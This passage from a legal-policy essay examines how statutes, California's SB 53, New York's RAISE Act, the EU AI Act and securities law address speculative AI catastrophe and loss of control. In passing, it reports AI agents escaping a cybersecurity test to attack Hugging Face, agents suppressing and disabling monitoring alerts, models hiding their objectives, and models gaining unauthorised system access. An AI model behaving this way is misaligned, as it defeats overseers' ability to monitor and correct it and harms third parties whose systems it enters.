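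The documents could then supply some of the evidence that an outsider lacks. If they showed that a company's models had repeatedly broken into other people's computers, the FTC could allege injuries that had already happened and argue that more were likely. If a company had told customers its safeguards were better than they were, the FTC could allege deception without proving any injury. The FTC could make either claim without estimating the chance of extinction, but neither would give it an obvious basis for preventing extinction.

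### What an AI statute would have to say

Congress could give an AI regulator clearer authority than any of these agencies had. A provision for acting on argued risk might read:

> The agency may restrict the development or release of an AI system that, in its judgment, may reasonably be anticipated to endanger the public through loss of human control. It shall consider the severity and probability of the harm together. If the best available evidence supports a plausible mechanism for the harm, the agency may act even if the harm has never occurred and nobody can quantify its probability.

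Each part answers a problem that an agency has already met in court.

| Words in the provision | Problem they address |
|---|---|
| "development or release" and "loss of human control" | A court may want clear permission for a step this large, as in *West Virginia* |
| "in its judgment" | Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute after *Loper Bright* |
| "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" | The manufacturers in *Ethyl* demanded proof of actual harm |
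| "severity and probability ... together" | A court may read "likely" to exclude improbable disasters, as in the LabMD case |
| "although the harm has never occurred" | Wilkey wanted evidence of past harm |
| "nobody can quantify its probability" | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ignored a risk for lack of a number |
| "best available evidence supports a plausible mechanism" | An agency could otherwise act on conjecture, which the court in *Pfizer* would not allow |

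The last condition matters most if the statute is to avoid Pascal's mugging. The agency would have to explain how control would be lost, cite whatever tests exist for each step and answer serious critics. A judge could check that work without deciding whether the chance of disaster was 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

The agency would also need power to gather evidence before it found any danger. Stevens allowed OSHA to monitor workplaces where exposure was below the legal limit for this reason. An AI regulator could require developers to report incidents, test their models for particular abilities and give inspectors access to unreleased models. It should also be able to issue orders milder than a ban, such as a delay or tighter security, since the courts in *Ethyl* and *Reserve Mining* were more willing to accept uncertain evidence when the remedy was gradual.

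Congress could go further and make developers prove that their systems are safe. Stevens noted that Congress had already shifted the burden of proof in some laws about toxic substances, and makers of new medicines must show that their products are safe and effective before selling them. But nobody can test whether a much more capable AI system would escape human control everywhere at once, the way a drug company can test a medicine on a few thousand patients. Developers might never be able to provide strong proof on that point, so a statute that demanded it could amount to a ban, and Congress would have to decide whether it wanted one.

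## California's SB 53 and securities disclosure: duties that apply before any harm

California has already gone part of the way towards such a statute. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI developers to take precautions against catastrophes. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Experts he had asked for advice then argued that lawmakers could act on harms nobody had yet observed, much as people can predict what a nuclear weapon will do without watching one explode. In September 2025 he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

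### A risk defined by its size

SB 53 covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

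1. giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

The legislature declared that "there is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control, but it did not find that any of these disasters was likely. Unlike a plaintiff in federal court, it did not have to show that the danger was imminent or that it came from one particular company.

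The definition gives exact figures for the size of the harm but not for its probability. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 60 people, and another has a 1 in 1 million chance of killing 8 billion. Both disasters are large enough to count. If "material" refers only to probability, the first risk is more material. If it also includes severity, as the court in *Ethyl* thought "endanger" did, the second is far more material, with 8,000 expected deaths against 0.06. For now, developers largely choose between these readings themselves, because SB 53 lets them set their own thresholds for deciding which models could be dangerous.

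### What developers must publish and report

The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

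Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties, but every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A court might therefore have to decide what a reasonable company would have believed about a disaster that has never happened.

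SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release. If its own framework allowed the release, a company could truthfully report a serious risk and still release the model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

The reporting duty also has gaps. The July attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 of OpenAI's agents according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), may not have been a critical safety incident. It injured nobody, and the known damage, including access to five customer datasets, looks far smaller than $1 billion. An incident without injuries can still count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this shows a materially increased catastrophic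 risk. But that category excludes behaviour during a test designed to elicit it, and the agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they escaped.

In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If the agents did this by deception, outside a test, SB 53 might have required the company to tell the state even though nobody was hurt.

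### Who can sue under SB 53

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The public can do little to help with enforcement, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and, from 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

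SB 53 gives some employees a right to sue. It protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee who loses her job for reporting this does not have to prove that the danger was real. She has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Her suit could bring a risk derived from argument before a judge, although she would be suing over her job.

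Other people might try California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets anyone who has lost money or property through an "unlawful" business practice ask a court to stop it. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers sue under this law over violations of a federal banking statute, even though that statute itself gave them no right to sue. A customer of an AI company could attempt the same with SB 53. The act reserves only its civil penalty to the Attorney General, though the company would argue that the legislature left all enforcement to that office. Under either reading, someone who has lost no money or property and only fears a catastrophe could not sue.

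California can act on future harm under its own laws. Its November 2026 suit against OpenAI relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. In its complaint, the state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and warns that anything connected to the internet "could be at risk in a future loss-of-control event", according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The California Attorney General's Office argues in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The lawyers in *Clapper* failed with a similar argument about their own precautions, but a state suing in its own courts for the public does not have to meet the federal standing test. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out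 for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

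The amendments replaced the ban with duties to disclose. Even the statement of purpose in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's words about "due care" in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". But New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme.

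The EU's AI Act defines the risk it covers more broadly. A "systemic risk" is one specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and lists no scenarios. A code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance names four risks, including loss of control. Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

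| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The same | Presumed dangerous enough above 10²⁵ |
| How probable the harm must be | "Foreseeable and material" | The same | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" |
| Can officials stop a release? | No | No | Yes, the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General and the new office | European Commission |
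| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can a private person sue for a violation? | Only whistleblowers, over retaliation | No | No |

The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. If a company earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in every quarter of a year, a 3 per cent fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. This requires evidence, but nobody needs to have been harmed yet. Europeans still cannot get compensation until harm has occurred, even under new EU product liability rules that cover software and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026.

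### Federal pre-emption

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where that happens. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump signed an order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws and required officials to identify laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information.

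A president cannot cancel a state law by order without an act of Congress, a court ruling or a valid federal regulation. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have obtained any of these against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and no company seems to have challenged either law directly. Newsom defended SB 53 partly by pointing to the "absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If the federal government creates strict enough rules on reporting incidents, SB 53 lets state officials accept compliance with those rules in place of the state's own reporting rules.

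### When a law about conjectural harm restricts speech

A legislature can normally regulate business on little evidence. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that an economic regulation may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". SB 53 would easily pass that test. But judges require more than speculation when a law restricts or compels speech, and SB 53 consists largely of duties to write and publish.

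| Kind of law | What the government must show about the harm | Leading case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary economic regulation | That a legislator could rationally believe in it | *Beach Communications* (1993) |
| A duty to state uncontroversial facts about a product or service | That it is "potentially real not purely hypothetical" | *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) |
| A burden on speech that does not depend on its content | That it is "real, not merely conjectural" | *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) |
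| A restriction based on what the speech says | That there is an "actual problem" | *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants* (2011) |

The Court in *Turner* was less hostile to forecasts than the quotation suggests. Congress had required cable companies to carry local television stations because it feared that many stations would otherwise fail. The justices accepted that legislators have to predict events without complete data, but they wanted evidence for the prediction and sent the case back for more. After another 18 months of fact-finding, the Court upheld the law 5–4 in 1997.

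*Brown* concerned California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The state's experts had found small correlations between violent games and aggression, and one of them admitted that cartoons had similar effects. California asked the Court for the leeway it had given Congress in *Turner*. The Court refused because the law singled out speech for its content, and said that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Justice Breyer, in dissent, would have deferred to the legislature, as he usually did when others found a harm too uncertain.

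A company challenging SB 53 would rely on *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online businesses report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court thought the rule forced companies to give opinions on a disputed subject. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the same court rejected a compulsory cancer warning for glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, because scientists disagreed about the danger. A company could say that experts disagree even more about AI catastrophes. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit also temporarily blocked a California law that requires large companies to report their financial risks from climate change. It is debatable whether safety disclosure belongs with these cases.

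California would answer that SB 53 does not require developers to express any particular view. A developer that honestly thinks the danger is small can say so. The reports concern how the company's own product behaves, whereas the businesses in *NetChoice* had to judge what other people had published. In *NIFLA* the Supreme Court said it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible". Even if the duty to publish a safety framework regulates speech, the duty to follow it regulates conduct.

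The state's case seems strongest for incident reports, which are factual and mostly confidential, like the accident reports that many industries file. Published assessments of catastrophic risk are more open to legal challenge because they require a judgement on a disputed question. The escapes of 2026 would help California show that loss of control is "real". The state would still have to argue that those incidents indicate a risk of 50 deaths, an inference that a court might accept under *Turner* but probably not under *Brown*.

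### Basic v. Levinson: probability times magnitude

Securities law has made companies discuss uncertain events for much longer. In 1977 and 1978 Basic, a steel industry supplier, publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it was. Shareholders who sold after the denials but before Basic agreed to a takeover at $46 a share sued under Rule 10b-5, which forbids misleading statements about important matters in connection with securities trades. Some courts had held that merger talks were not important to investors until the two sides agreed on a price and structure.

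In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected that rule. Justice Blackmun wrote that the importance, or materiality, of an uncertain event depends on a balance of the "probability that the event will occur and the anticipated magnitude of the event". He took the test from a case about a mining company that had drilled one very promising hole. Under this test, a small chance of a large enough event can be material. The simplest way to balance the two factors is to multiply them.

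Suppose that a company worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, has a 1 per cent chance of losing everything in an AI disaster. The expected loss is

0.01 × $1.75 trillion = $17.5 billion.

Anthropic's shares closed that day at $97.17, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), so the expected loss would be about 97 cents a share. In total, it would be more than four times the $3.9 billion of cash flow that Mowshowitz reports for the first half of the year. An investor would surely want to know about a risk that large. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss falls to $175 million, or about a cent a share, and many investors wouldn't care.

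Although this test multiplies a harm's probability by its size, it is fairly safe from Pascal's mugging. A shareholder can't lose more than her shares are worth, so once a catastrophe is big enough to make them worthless, making it bigger doesn't increase the expected loss. An invented disaster with a 1 in 1 billion chance gives Anthropic's shareholders a total expected loss of $1,750, whether it would kill a thousand people or everyone.

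The same limit makes the test a poor guide to how much the public should worry. If regulators valued 8 billion lives at $10 million each, a 1 per cent chance of extinction would have an expected cost of $800 trillion, about 46,000 times the investors' figure. The legislature took the opposite approach in SB 53, excluding falls in share value from the $1 billion threshold for property damage.

### Anthropic's prospectus

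*Basic* sets the test for which facts are material, but it does not require companies to disclose them. For a company selling shares to the public, that duty comes from other rules, one of which requires it to discuss the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky". Here "speculative", a word courts use as a reason to dismiss claims, describes what a company must discuss.

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). They run to almost 70,000 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In the most quoted sentence, Anthropic reports that people inside and outside the company are concerned that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate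 safeguards, could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at hiding their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well their aims match the company's intentions "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The measurements behind a risk estimate could then become less reliable as the models become more capable, which would make the risk harder to prove. The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which is a problem for Weil's proposal because it relies on compulsory insurance.

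A risk factor is weak evidence that a company thinks a disaster is likely. Under *Basic*, a company may have to mention a disaster it considers very unlikely, because the loss would be so large. Its lawyers also have good reason to include anything that might matter. If a prospectus leaves out a material fact, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them, while an extra paragraph of warnings has almost no downside. Some opponents of advanced AI have treated the sentence about humanity as a confession, but it gives no probability, and Direct Message News points out that the danger it describes depends on missing safeguards.

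The prospectus is better evidence that Anthropic knew about the danger than of how large the risk was. A plaintiff could quote it against Anthropic, as a party's own statement, if the company claimed that nobody could have foreseen a loss of control. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, but that estimate is for AI in general, not his company's products.

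Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks the filing plays the danger down, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats misbehaving models as an ordinary business problem. An investor who agreed could argue that the warnings were misleadingly mild. But Amodei's estimate was already public, and a court may find that the filing did not mislead investors about something they could easily have read elsewhere.

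Companies have less freedom in how they describe events that have already occurred. Facebook warned investors that misuse of its users' data could hurt its business, when a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had already misused that data. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed shareholders to sue because a warning that something might happen can mislead people if it already has. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on it. The Ninth Circuit's decision may help explain why Anthropic did more than warn that its models could cause harm. According to Mills, it also disclosed that four of them had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and said it had found no evidence that they were pursuing aims beyond their assigned tasks.

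Investors can enforce securities disclosure rules themselves, unlike people who are only exposed to the risk. They too must wait for an injury, because they generally have to show that they lost money when the truth came out. But the injury can be a fall in the share price after a company admits that its safety claims were false, which could happen long before any catastrophe.
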